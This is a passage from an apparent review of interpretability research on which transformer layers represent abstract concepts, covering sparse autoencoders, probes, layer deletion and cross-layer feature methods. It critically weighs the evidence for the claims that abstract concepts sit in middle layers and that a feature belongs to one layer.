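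### The shape of the dictionary in Gemma 2

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) compares layers without deciding what each feature means. It uses public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, and treats the direction of each feature as a point in space. It then measures how evenly the points spread over their 100 widest dimensions.

The features' variance falls roughly as a power law from the widest dimension to the narrowest, with an exponent of −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 (50% depth) and −0.25 at layer 24 (96%). If the power law held exactly, the hundredth-widest dimension would have 33% of the variance of the widest at layer 0, 11% at layer 12 and 32% at layer 24. The variance is therefore concentrated in fewer dimensions at half depth than near either end.

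This is one of the few measurements with a clear extreme in the middle layers. Li and colleagues say it "may hint" that these layers compress information, perhaps to represent high-level abstractions efficiently. But a steep slope can have other causes, such as a dictionary with hundreds of closely related programming features, which would crowd many points into a few dimensions whether or not the features were abstract.

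Their second result by layer is harder to use. They report that features cluster most strongly in the middle layers, and they measure clustering by how far the entropy of the cloud falls below its maximum. A larger value should therefore mean more clustering, yet they describe the value as lower in the middle layers.

### Features for one language and features for many

Whether a feature responds across languages is easier to measure than most kinds of abstraction, because researchers know which language each text is in. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) surveyed all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B with text in 15 languages. It used SAEs trained on the MLP output, with 131,072 features per layer, or about 2.1 million in total.

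For each feature, they calculated the percentage of tokens on which it was active in each language and rescaled the 15 results to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ)

Here pₖ is the rescaled value for language k. Entropy ranges from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to ln 15 (about 2.71), for a feature equally active in all 15. The researchers kept only features that, in at least one language, were active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the text samples. They assigned each feature to every language in which it was at least half as active as in the language where it was most active.

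Andrylie and colleagues found 540 features specific to one language, mostly in the middle to late layers, and another 503 shared by two or more languages. Features shared by two to eight languages were also mostly in the middle to late layers, but those shared by nine to fifteen were concentrated in the early to middle layers. The researchers see this as support for an account in which early layers convert text into a language-independent form, middle layers work with that form, and late layers convert the result back into a particular language.

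Where the study finds abstract features depends on the definition of abstraction. They are in the middle and late layers if a feature for French counts as abstract, but in the early and middle layers if an abstract feature must not distinguish French from Thai.

The filter also limits what the survey can show. It kept 1,043 features, about 0.05% of the total, because they were active very often. A feature for the Louvre or for flattery would almost certainly not qualify. A feature that is active on a tenth of all tokens in nine or more languages might respond to punctuation or position in a sentence, neither of which requires much abstraction. The researchers leave closer study of the shared features to future work.

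*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a more central peak, with the language entropy of a model's features following an upside-down U across the layers. In its account, early layers are specific to the input language, entropy rises sharply in the middle layers as a shared representation forms, and a small set of frequently active features in the final layers helps determine which language the model writes.

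Researchers doing such studies have to decide which activations to count. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict the outputs of MLP steps, and whose features can contribute to several layers. It calculates language entropy twice, from each feature's 100 strongest examples and from about 4 million tokens. The trend over depth was similar, but the larger sample gave higher entropy, and the two results differed most in the earliest layers.

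The researchers think this is probably because many features at layer 0 respond to a single token. With only about 28,000 features available for several languages, some of these also fire on unrelated tokens and can look multilingual by accident. The researchers report only the strongest examples, which lowers the figures for the early layers most and so should make any rise towards the middle look steeper. Andrylie and colleagues count every activation above zero, though their frequency filter should exclude most features that look multilingual by accident.

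### Features tied to particular tokens

The weakest requirement for an abstract feature is that it doesn't depend on one token. Researchers can compare layers on this point much more easily since the release of large sets of SAEs. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* describes two of these sets, Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models and the 256 SAEs of Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B.

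*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) measured how common single-token features are at different depths. In GPT-2, 91% of them are in the first layer. In the Gemma models, they are spread over the first five layers, which is the first 19% of Gemma 2 2B. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, halfway through the model, they make up 0.92% to 0.99% of features across eight kinds of SAE.

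This fits the usual account of early layers, but it helps little in choosing a middle one. If 99% of features at half depth pass the test, passing it is almost no evidence that a feature stands for a concept. The big change also happens well before the middle third of the model.

Surface patterns more complex than a single token are also found beyond the early layers. *ScopeSAE* uses a method that selects a layer separately for each token. The paper sorts a sample of features into types and reports which layers the method selected when those features were active. For a type that combines token-level patterns, syntax and noise, 25.5% of the selected layers were shallow, 34.4% were in the middle and 40.1% were deep. For features that respond to a family of related words, most of the selected layers were shallow, but 34.8% were deep. These figures describe one method's choices, not the number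 of features in each layer, but they are a good reason not to call a feature abstract just because it comes from a deep layer.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models represent abstract concepts, counts features in the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B in two ways. The first count includes every feature that responded to the nouns in the paper's dataset, and the second includes only features that responded to at least five nouns from the same category. The first count rose from about 1,500 at layer 17 (53% of the model's depth) to about 3,500 at layer 24 (74%), then stayed constant. The second count, which is closer to most definitions of abstraction, rose slightly after layer 15 (47%) and stayed nearly flat until it jumped at the last layer.

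The researchers suggest that the first group reflects the model settling on its next word, while the second reflects the general theme of the text. That interpretation is tentative, but neither count peaks in the middle layers. Because the first group grows so much faster, category-level features become a smaller share of the noun-related features between layers 17 and 24, although their number hardly changes. Whether they appear to decline or level off therefore depends on whether a study reports their share or their number.

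### How much depends on the label

Most of the evidence for features of discourse and style in late layers comes from labels written by a language model. Andrylie and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 40 of the strongest examples for each language-specific feature and asked it to describe what they had in common. It labeled early features as being about word endings and function words, middle ones about phrases and clauses, and deep ones about sentence structure, conversation and style. Their main examples of style are two English features at layer 15, which is the last of the 16 layers (100% depth) because numbering starts at 0.

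GPT-4.1 labels one of them as structural elements of formal or factual writing, but the examples it gives are numbers, dates, conjunctions, punctuation and proper nouns, which are all very common. A reader could describe that list as a style of writing or as a loose collection of surface patterns, and only the first description makes the feature sound abstract. The selection method also makes broad labels more likely, because the examples for a feature that is active in nearly every English text tend to have little specific in common.

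The researchers tested the labels by having a model use them to predict whether a feature would be active on new text. Median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.64, so the model missed about a third of the text on which features were active. The labels may roughly describe a feature's strongest activations but leave out much of what it does. One feature specific to Japanese, at layer 8 (56%), is also strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

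Some labels are more convincing because they are narrow. A Thai feature for the word "Thailand" is at layer 5 (38% depth), a Portuguese one for "Brazil" is at layer 7 (50%), and a Hindi one for "Pakistan" is at layer 10 (69%). These concepts are similar, but their depths span almost a third of the model.

Labels chosen by people have similar problems. Gurnee and colleagues started with a list of properties and probed for neurons that matched them. They found neurons that seemed to represent different kinds of athlete, but averaging the activations for every token in the vocabulary showed that most of these neurons responded to a sport in general, and the "ice hockey player" neuron appeared to be about Canada. Another neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section headings accounted for the rest.

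A high interpretability score does not show that a feature is abstract. The score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity, and a feature that responds to a single token is very easy to describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), SAE features outscored the alternatives most clearly in the early layers. Scores were much lower when the researchers tested descriptions on randomly chosen text alone, without the examples that activated the feature most strongly.

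*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) provides the most serious warning. It compares SAEs trained on ordinary language models with SAEs trained on models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Under some conditions, the average interpretability scores were surprisingly similar. A measure of how widely a feature's activations are spread over different tokens did separate the two, and indicated that the trained models' features were more abstract, especially in later layers. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, but it includes a comparison with untrained models, which a survey of labels alone lacks.

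### Testing premise 1

Premise 1, that abstract concepts are mainly in the middle layers, is best supported when "abstract" means shared across languages. Even then, in the Llama survey, the most widely shared features are in the early to middle layers, so they may peak before that model's halfway point.

The evidence suggests that features for patterns extending over long stretches of text are found in a wider range of layers. Dedicated context neurons are mostly in the middle of the Pythia models, but BERT's long-range features peak in its second half, and the Llama features labelled as style are at the very end. According to an informal note on Anthropic's eight-layer model, its most high-level features are also mainly after the midpoint. Features become much less dependent on particular tokens over the first layers, and this trend may continue to the end. None of this suggests that a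 model has fewer such features at 70% depth than at 50%.

For the other two meanings, premise 1 is largely untested. The examples of features that respond to both text and images, or to both instances and discussion of an idea, come from a single layer in Claude 3 Sonnet. A researcher who wants to remove sarcasm or deception can't infer the best layer for doing so from the layers where features for French or punctuation appear.

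Testing one concept directly would be fairly easy with the public SAEs. A test for sarcasm would need sarcastic remarks, sincere remarks in nearly the same words, translations of both, and passages that discuss sarcasm without using any. Running these texts through SAEs at every layer would show which features respond to which group, and at what depth a single feature begins to respond to sarcasm in several languages but not to the sincere versions. Because the researcher knows in advance which remarks are sarcastic, the result wouldn't depend on a label written afterwards.

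## What probes, embeddings and layer deletion show about depth

Researchers have also compared layers without sparse features, by training the same kind of probe at every layer, using each layer's activations as embeddings of whole texts, and running models with a layer removed. The results mostly agree about the two ends of a model, where activations are too close to either the tokens just read or the token about to be written. They agree much less about which layer in between is best, which often depends on the task.

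### Embeddings from every layer

An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, used to group similar documents or rank search results. People usually take it from a model's last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. Their models included Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba, which isn't a transformer. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle of the model.

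The comparison slightly favours the intermediate layers because it compares the best of many layers with the last one. Chance could explain part of a 2% gain, but could hardly explain a 16% gain. Intermediate layers also include ones far from the middle, so a better result at 85% depth counts as much as one at 50%.

Skean and colleagues explain the result by compression. They measure how evenly the vectors for a prompt's tokens spread over different directions. They use the same entropy formula as Andrylie and colleagues' language survey, but apply it to each direction's share of the vectors' total squared length, so the entropy is low when a few directions dominate. In Pythia, the entropy dips sharply in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in larger models. The researchers think these layers compress enough to remove the noise of individual tokens, but not so much that they lose what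 distinguishes one text from another. The result resembles Li and colleagues' finding that the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B are concentrated in fewer dimensions at half depth.

But BERT's entropy stays high at every layer and Mamba's changes little, and their intermediate layers also beat the last one, so a deep dip in entropy can't be the whole explanation. Skean and colleagues also tested five image models. Four improved all the way to the last layer. The fifth, AIM, predicts an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text, and it had both the dip and its best accuracy in the intermediate layers. The researchers conclude that this kind of training causes the compression. If so, the middle layers may do well partly because the last ones specialise in predicting the next token.

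Embedding quality is also an unreliable guide to where a concept is located, because a later layer can produce worse embeddings without losing the concept. Suppose that texts on two topics differ by 2 units along one direction, and that texts with different likely next words differ along another. At half depth the next-word difference is 1 unit, so texts on the same topic are closest together and clustering recovers the topics. By the last layer the next-word difference has grown to 6 units, and clustering groups the texts by next word instead. A probe could still read the topics as easily as before, because they are still 2 units apart.

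### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted one layer at a time or swapped two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and changes near the end also tended to do more damage than changes in the middle. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

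Concepts could still be present at half depth despite this result, because deleting layer 16 removes only what that layer adds and leaves everything earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. The result suggests that a single middle layer rarely adds anything the rest of the model can't replace or do without. Lad and colleagues suggest redundancy or self-repair as the reason. Either would be a problem for premise 2, that a feature belongs to the layer where researchers find it.

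They combine these results with other measurements into a hypothesis of four stages:

| Stage | What the model does | Evidence | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens | First layers |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | A probe for word meaning improves | Up to about the midpoint |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear | From about 50%, with most such neurons near 85% |
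| Residual sharpening | Removes features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens take over | Roughly the last 10% |

The probe for word meaning is the part most relevant to premise 1. It decides whether a word such as "bank" means the same thing in two sentences. Across model families, its accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final operation to an intermediate residual stream as if it came from the last layer. At the depth where the probe did best, the logit lens predictions were still very uncertain. The models seemed to represent the word's meaning before using it to choose the next token.

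Of the results that don't use sparse features, this is probably the best support for premise 1, because one test found a real peak in the middle of many models. But telling two senses of a word apart takes little abstraction. In BERT, a sparse feature had already separated the senses of "left" by 33% depth. And the fall after the peak shows only that the meaning becomes harder to read with a linear probe. The model may still have it in another form.

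### Harder tasks and deeper layers

Other probing work seems to put complex concepts later. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) used nine yes-or-no datasets to train probes at every layer of nine Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models, with 18 to 40 layers each. They concluded that models typically acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers.

Part of that conclusion follows from how they define complexity. They call a dataset easy if probes do well on it in early or middle layers, and complex if probes succeed only in deeper layers or not at all. They also measured difficulty separately, by asking three chat models the questions directly and averaging their accuracy. The table lists the datasets from hardest to easiest by that average.

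| Dataset | Question | Chat models' accuracy | Probe accuracy over depth | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinflip | Is the coin still heads up? | 59% | Peaks in the middle | Complex |
| CommonClaim | Is this general claim true? | 65% | Levels off early | Easy |
| Sarcasm | Is this headline sarcastic? | 66% | Levels off in intermediate layers | Easy |
| StrategyQA | A question that needs unstated steps | 70% | Peaks in the middle | Complex |
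| Counterfact | Is this factual statement true? | 71% | Improves in deeper layers | Complex |
| HateEval | Is this tweet hate speech? | 76% | Levels off early | Easy |
| STSA | Is this film review positive? | 91% | Levels off in intermediate layers | Easy |
| Cities | Is this city in this country? | 92% | Rises sharply, then levels off | Easy |
| IMDb | Is this film review positive? | 94% | Levels off in intermediate layers | Easy |

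Jin and colleagues say the two measures agree, but CommonClaim and Sarcasm are harder for the chat models than two of the three datasets labelled complex. Probe accuracy on the two reasoning datasets, Coinflip and StrategyQA, peaks in the middle layers and then declines. Only Counterfact clearly fits the claim that harder concepts need deeper layers.

Levelling off early can also mean that a probe has learned very little. The researchers define a converging point by the ratio of one layer's accuracy to the previous layer's, which must be within 3% of 1. A probe that stays close to guessing meets this condition from the start, and Jin and colleagues themselves note that tasks with little change in accuracy converge early. (As printed, their formula picks the last layer that meets the condition, which would put nearly every converging point at the top of the model. Their discussion makes sense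 only if they mean the layer where the plateau begins.)

Sarcasm is the kind of concept people might want to remove, and the sarcasm result favours intermediate layers. But each example is a single headline, so the probe never has to use clues from earlier paragraphs, and it may have learned how sarcastic headlines tend to be worded.

The same concept can also appear at different depths depending on the model and the prompt. Larger models generally reached their plateau at a smaller percentage of their depth. In Gemma-2B, which has 18 layers, putting "aaa" or "bbb" in front of each question made the plateau start at a later layer. A layer that suits one model and one style of prompt may therefore be a poor choice for another.

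### Probes and SAEs on an Othello board

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model should represent at a given word, so when a probe and an SAE give different results about depth, it is hard to say which is right. OthelloGPT avoids this problem. It is an eight-layer transformer that researchers trained to predict a legal next move in randomly played games of the board game Othello. Its input contains only the moves, but these determine which of the 64 squares are occupied and by which player.

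Linear probes can read this board from the model's activations. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the probes labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" for the player whose turn it was, instead of as black or white. They reached high accuracy by layer 4, which is 50% depth if the numbering starts at 1 and 63% if it starts at 0.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, used probes and SAEs at every layer. Their probes for the contents of each square kept improving with depth. They also looked for SAE features that indicate that a disc is stable, meaning the opponent can't flip it for the rest of the game. These features were most common in layers 2 to 4 of 8 (25% to 50% depth), and the researchers write that later layers "do not appear to learn stability".

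Du and colleagues' own counts are less clear-cut. For each of two random seeds, they counted how often each feature was a good predictor of a particular square's stability and listed the 20 features with the highest counts. Layers 2 to 4 account for about 72% of the cases in the first list and 55% in the second, while layers 5 to 8 still account for 24% and 36%. The researchers also warn that these features may be detecting edges and corners, where discs are often stable, rather than stability itself.

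The study uses maps of the board to compare the two methods' results for the contents of squares. The SAE features concentrated on corners and edges in layer 1, and on central squares and edges in layers 2 and 4, while the maps based on probes were more scattered. These maps show which squares stand out at a layer, but not which layer has the most accurate SAE features. Informal experiments from 2024 did compare accuracy across layers. SAE features for individual squares were more accurate around layers 2 to 4 than in later layers, while probe accuracy rose with depth. SAEs also missed most of the board features that probes could find. In an experiment that Du and colleagues cite, an SAE at layer 6 found only 9 of 180. The experiment's author later raised this to 33 by using earlier layers and a different SAE design.

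Both methods can be right, because a probe can combine any directions that help it, whereas an SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation vector from a few features. Late in the model, the relevant information is whether a move is legal, which depends on several squares at once. An SAE there might learn one feature for "squares A and B are both mine" and another for "A is mine but B isn't". Neither feature represents square A alone, but a probe that adds them can detect exactly when A is "mine". Relying on SAE features alone to erase a concept is therefore risky, because the concept may still be recoverable at a layer where the SAE has no feature for it.

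Choosing a layer is simpler when the goal is only detection. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which studies how to detect rule violations in OthelloGPT, reads the residual stream after layer 5 of 8 because accuracy is high there. This is a reasonable choice for detection, and it is based on a measurement of the same model. But high accuracy at layer 5 doesn't show where the model first computes the board state, or whether an edit at that layer would change its moves.

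### A band from 38% to 92% depth

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a study of much larger models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain makes a small part of its contents available to many processes at once. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and found it only in a band of layers.

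Their method, the Jacobian lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final residual stream, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

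scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the residual stream at layer ℓ, t and t′ are token positions, and W is the matrix that turns the model's final residual stream into token scores. If J is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary logit lens. The highest-scoring words are those the model is disposed to write now or later. For example, when the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

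The study used 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100, so it can locate a boundary to within about 4 points. Up to about 38% depth, the words the lens showed were mostly uninterpretable. Between about 38% and 92%, they were more abstract, and the same word often stayed at the top over several neighbouring tokens. In the last few layers, the lens mostly showed the next token.

All these measurements depend on the lens, which might fail in early layers, so the researchers also ran a test without it. They replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' token vectors and varied the proportions, using 40 sentences and 16 pairs of countries. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other. This makes it more likely that something changes at that depth, but the researchers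 say that parts of the workspace could operate earlier without the lens detecting them.

The band covers more than half of the model and extends far beyond the middle third. This supports the claim that abstract content is away from the two ends, but not the narrower claim that it is mainly in the middle. When a concept appears also depends on when the model computes it. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 had 21 at the top of the list at around 71% depth and 42 about eight percentage points later. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. A concept's role can also change with depth. In one task, the model needed the earlier directions for a concept to avoid mentioning it, and the later ones to name it.

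The lens also captures only part of what the model represents. It covers concepts that correspond to a single token, and its directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

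## Whether a feature belongs to one layer

Premise 2 of the argument for a middle layer is that a feature belongs to the layer where researchers find it. This is mostly wrong for SAEs trained on the residual stream, because they also find features written by much earlier layers. How many layers a feature lasts for is less clear, because researchers use different tests for whether two layers have the same feature.

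### Written, readable and used

The model writes a feature at the layer whose attention or MLP step adds the feature's direction to the residual stream. The feature is readable at every layer where a probe or an SAE can detect it. A layer uses the feature if its output would change without the feature.

The table follows one token through an invented model with six layers and three numbers per vector. The direction (1, 0, 0) stands for "French", so the first number shows how strongly the feature is present.

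| After | This step adds | Residual stream | Strength of "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector | – | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Layer 1 (17%) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | 0 |
| Layer 2 (33%) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 3 |
| Layer 3 (50%) | (0.2, 1, 2) | (3.2, 3, 3) | 3.2 |
| Layer 4 (67%) | (−0.1, 2, 1) | (3.1, 5, 4) | 3.1 |
| Layer 5 (83%) | (0, 0, 4) | (3.1, 5, 8) | 3.1 |
| Layer 6 (100%) | (−3, 1, 0) | (0.1, 6, 8) | 0.1 |

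Layer 2 writes the feature. Layers 3 and 4 hardly affect it, because nothing they add cancels it. Suppose layer 5 adds its 4 units, which make French words more likely, only if the first number is large. Then layer 5 uses the feature, and layer 6 removes it. The feature is readable from the end of layer 2 (33% depth) to the end of layer 5 (83%). An SAE trained on the activations after layer 3 would find it at 50% depth, even though layer 3 contributed almost nothing to it. SAEs trained on the activations after layers 2, 3, 4 and 5 would each learn their own copy.

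The feature also becomes a smaller part of the vector as other additions accumulate, falling from 64% of the vector's squared length after layer 2 to 19% after layer 4. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) found that the average length of the residual stream vector also increases with depth in real models. Researchers usually rescale activations to a standard size before training an SAE, so a feature of constant strength looks weaker at later layers. It could be missing from the SAE's dictionary there even though a probe could still detect it easily.

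*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) predicts that the residual stream at middle layers encodes highly abstract features, because of the kinds of features that the MLPs and attention heads there interact with. This is a reasonable guess about which features are readable in the middle layers, but the example shows that we can infer little about what layer 3 does from the fact that a feature is readable there.

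### When several layers share the work

In the example, one layer writes the whole feature. Templeton and colleagues suspect that features can also be in cross-layer superposition, where several layers each write part of a feature. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) explains why this would be natural. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so two neighbouring layers are almost like parallel branches, except that the later one also receives what the earlier one wrote. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can split a single step between two layers.

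Suppose layers 11, 12 and 13 of a 24-layer model each write 1 unit of a sarcasm feature. An SAE trained on the MLP output of layer 12 would receive only that layer's unit, which may be too weak for the SAE to learn. The residual stream after layer 12, at 50% depth, already contains 2 units.

However, a third of the sarcasm signal is still missing at that point, and an edit there would not directly remove what layer 13 adds. The signal is complete after layer 13, but the SAE does not show that three layers produced it.

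Training a separate SAE at every layer creates a different problem, because a feature that spans several layers is counted once in each. Lindsey and colleagues describe a model in which two features are present over five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three layers. Separate SAEs would list 13 features, although the model has only three.

### Following features from layer to layer

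One way to find out how many layers a feature lasts is to look for it in the dictionaries of neighbouring layers. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using public SAEs with 24,576 features at each of the model's 12 layers. They correlated the activations of features in adjacent layers over 10 million tokens. A feature "passes through" if some feature in the next layer has a correlation of at least 0.95 with it, and "disappears" if none does. A feature with no such counterpart in the previous layer "appears".

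They followed a feature for panic through six dictionaries, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 from each layer to the next. These SAEs read the residual stream just before each layer, so the first one sees only the token vectors and information about their positions. The sixth panic feature also has a match in the next dictionary, at 50% depth. A researcher who had only that dictionary would find a feature for panic in the middle of the model, although the chain starts before the first layer has computed anything. (Each correlation compares only neighbouring layers, so the two ends of the chain may be less alike.)

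Such a chain is hard to notice from the labels. The correlations suggest that the features fire on nearly the same tokens, but GPT-3.5 described them as terms related to panic and anxiety at layer 0, the word "panic" at layer 2, and words related to urgency or crisis at layer 4. Someone comparing only those labels might conclude that the model develops a more general concept in later layers.

Most features don't last this long by the same test. More than half appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers. These percentages depend on the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.95 after an experimenter used GPT-3.5 descriptions to judge whether random pairs of features had equivalent meanings. The researchers acknowledge that these descriptions are often inaccurate.

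A feature could also seem to disappear because the next SAE failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the next layer's activations that its SAE did not reconstruct. They found no sign of the features there, and suggest that they may have split or merged. For example, a feature at layer 2 (17% depth) responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 (33%) is specific to court evidence. Another feature at layer 2, for lamb, fires almost only when two features at layer 1 also fire, one for sheep and one for the word "Lamb". However, the search covered only each feature's old direction, so it could have missed a feature whose direction had changed.

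Features seem to last longer in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched each feature in one layer with exactly one feature in another by comparing the SAEs' weights, without running any text through the model. It then used a language model to judge whether the descriptions of the two features meant the same thing. For features from layers 10, 12 and 20 (42%, 50% and 81% depth), similarity to their matches declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers, or 19% of the model's depth.

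The results for Gemma and GPT-2 are consistent if a model often represents the same topic for several layers while the exact features for it keep changing. They seem to conflict because, if half of all features disappeared at random at each layer, only 3% would be left after five layers. But the Gemma test is much easier to pass, since two features can have similar descriptions without coming close to a correlation of 0.95. The studies also used different models.

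*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites the Gemma study as showing that most features in the residual stream remain relatively unchanged across layers. That claim is reasonable for neighbouring layers in the upper part of the model, but not for the first ten layers, where almost no feature pairs had the same meaning.

Balagansky and colleagues think that failure is mainly due to the SAEs' different levels of sparsity. On average, 141 features are active per token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When they chose SAEs with more similar sparsity, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations significantly better. So a feature can seem to appear or vanish at a layer just because that layer's SAE has a different level of sparsity. Any attempt to find the layer where a feature first appears should start with SAEs that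 have the same settings at every layer.

### When a feature's direction changes

Another approach avoids matching by training a single SAE for the whole model. Lawson and colleagues call this a multi-layer SAE. They trained it on residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example, so a feature has the same direction wherever it is active. Yun and colleagues' dictionary for BERT used the same idea. Lawson and colleagues mostly used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and their SAE could use 32 features for each vector.

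The researchers expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, as "French" does in the worked example. To test this, they calculated how each feature's activation is distributed over the layers:

share at layer ℓ = activation at layer ℓ / total activation over all layers

The variance of this distribution measures how widely the activity is spread across layers. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 10 for one token and only at layer 14 for another. The variance is 0 for each token alone but 4 for the two together, because both layers are 2 away from the average of 12.

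The results were close to this pattern. Over 10 million tokens, the average variance of a single feature was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features combined, so one feature can be active at very different depths. For a single token, the variance was about 1% to 10% of the feature's variance over many tokens. Many features were active at just one layer for a given token, but at a different layer for another token. A researcher would assign such a feature to one layer after one prompt, and could assign it to another after a second prompt.

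On this measure, a feature's spread across layers, taken over many tokens, broadly increases with model size. Lawson and colleagues also found that activations at neighbouring layers are more alike in larger models, which is consistent with this. But when they instead counted the layers at which a feature was active on more than 0.1% of tokens, the share of layers did not increase with model size. That count depends strongly on the threshold.

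When a feature is active for a single token at only a few layers, the underlying information may still be present at others. Each vector has only 32 active features, so a feature drops out as soon as 32 others are stronger. The model may also move the information to a different direction, which forces a multi-layer SAE to use a different feature for it. The researchers tried to correct for these changes of direction with a tuned lens, which applies a linear transformation at each layer to make the activations more like those of the last layer. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern was similar.

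The crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey and colleagues in October 2024, allows each feature to have a different direction at every layer. In the notation used above for SAEs, and with a standing for a layer's activations, it is:

f = ReLU(Σ Eˡ·aˡ + b)

âˡ = Dˡ·f + cˡ

A crosscoder has a separate encoder Eˡ and decoder Dˡ for each layer l, but it sums the contributions of all layers into one list of feature activations, f, for the whole model. A feature counts as the same across layers if it fires on the same tokens, whatever its direction in each layer. If a feature's direction turned by 30 degrees at each layer, always the same way, it would be at right angles to its starting point after three layers. A multi-layer SAE would need more than one feature to follow it, while a crosscoder would need only one.

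Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an unnamed 18-layer model and plotted the strength of 50 randomly chosen features at each layer. Most features peaked at one layer and weakened on either side. The drop was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many features remained substantial over most or all of the model. Each feature's direction was much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but it still shifted considerably, even between layers where the feature was strong.

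The results are preliminary, and the gradual rise of a feature has several possible explanations. The researchers point out that several layers may compute it together, or one may write it and the next amplify it. The crosscoder might also make features appear to span more layers than they do, because it reads all layers at once. For example, the token "Louvre" makes it likely that a France feature will be active in later layers, so the crosscoder could give that feature a direction at layer 1, before the model has identified the country.

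Even so, this experiment somewhat supports a weaker version of premise 2. Many features are strongest in one layer, though a researcher would often still find them several layers away.

### Separating what is new from what is carried forward

For concept removal, it would help to know which features a layer adds. Residualised SAEs, which *ReSAE* introduced in May 2026, approach this by subtracting what an earlier layer already predicts:

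r = h(later) − [A·h(earlier) + c]

Here h is the residual stream, and the matrix A and offset c give the best linear prediction of the later layer from the earlier one. The SAE for the later layer trains on the remainder, r. In the worked example, French has a strength of 3 after layer 2 and 3.1 after layer 4, so a prediction from layer 2 would account for nearly all of its strength after layer 4. An SAE trained on the remainder at layer 4 would be unlikely to learn a French feature.

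The researchers tested the method at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B (about 4%, 29%, 54% and 79% depth). They trained SAEs that could use 40, 80, 160 or 320 features per token. Ordinary SAEs explained 82% to 90% of the variance in the activations, compared with 78% to 86% for the residualised ones. But the residualised SAEs contained less duplication. With 80 active features, the average similarity between a feature's direction and its closest neighbour was 0.189, compared with 0.222 for the ordinary SAEs.

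They also replaced the activations at several layers at once with the SAEs' reconstructions. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, this increased the prediction loss by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs and by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualised ones, depending on how far apart the layers were. Ordinary SAEs seem to use part of their capacity on information carried forward from earlier layers, but these figures don't show how many of their features are copies.

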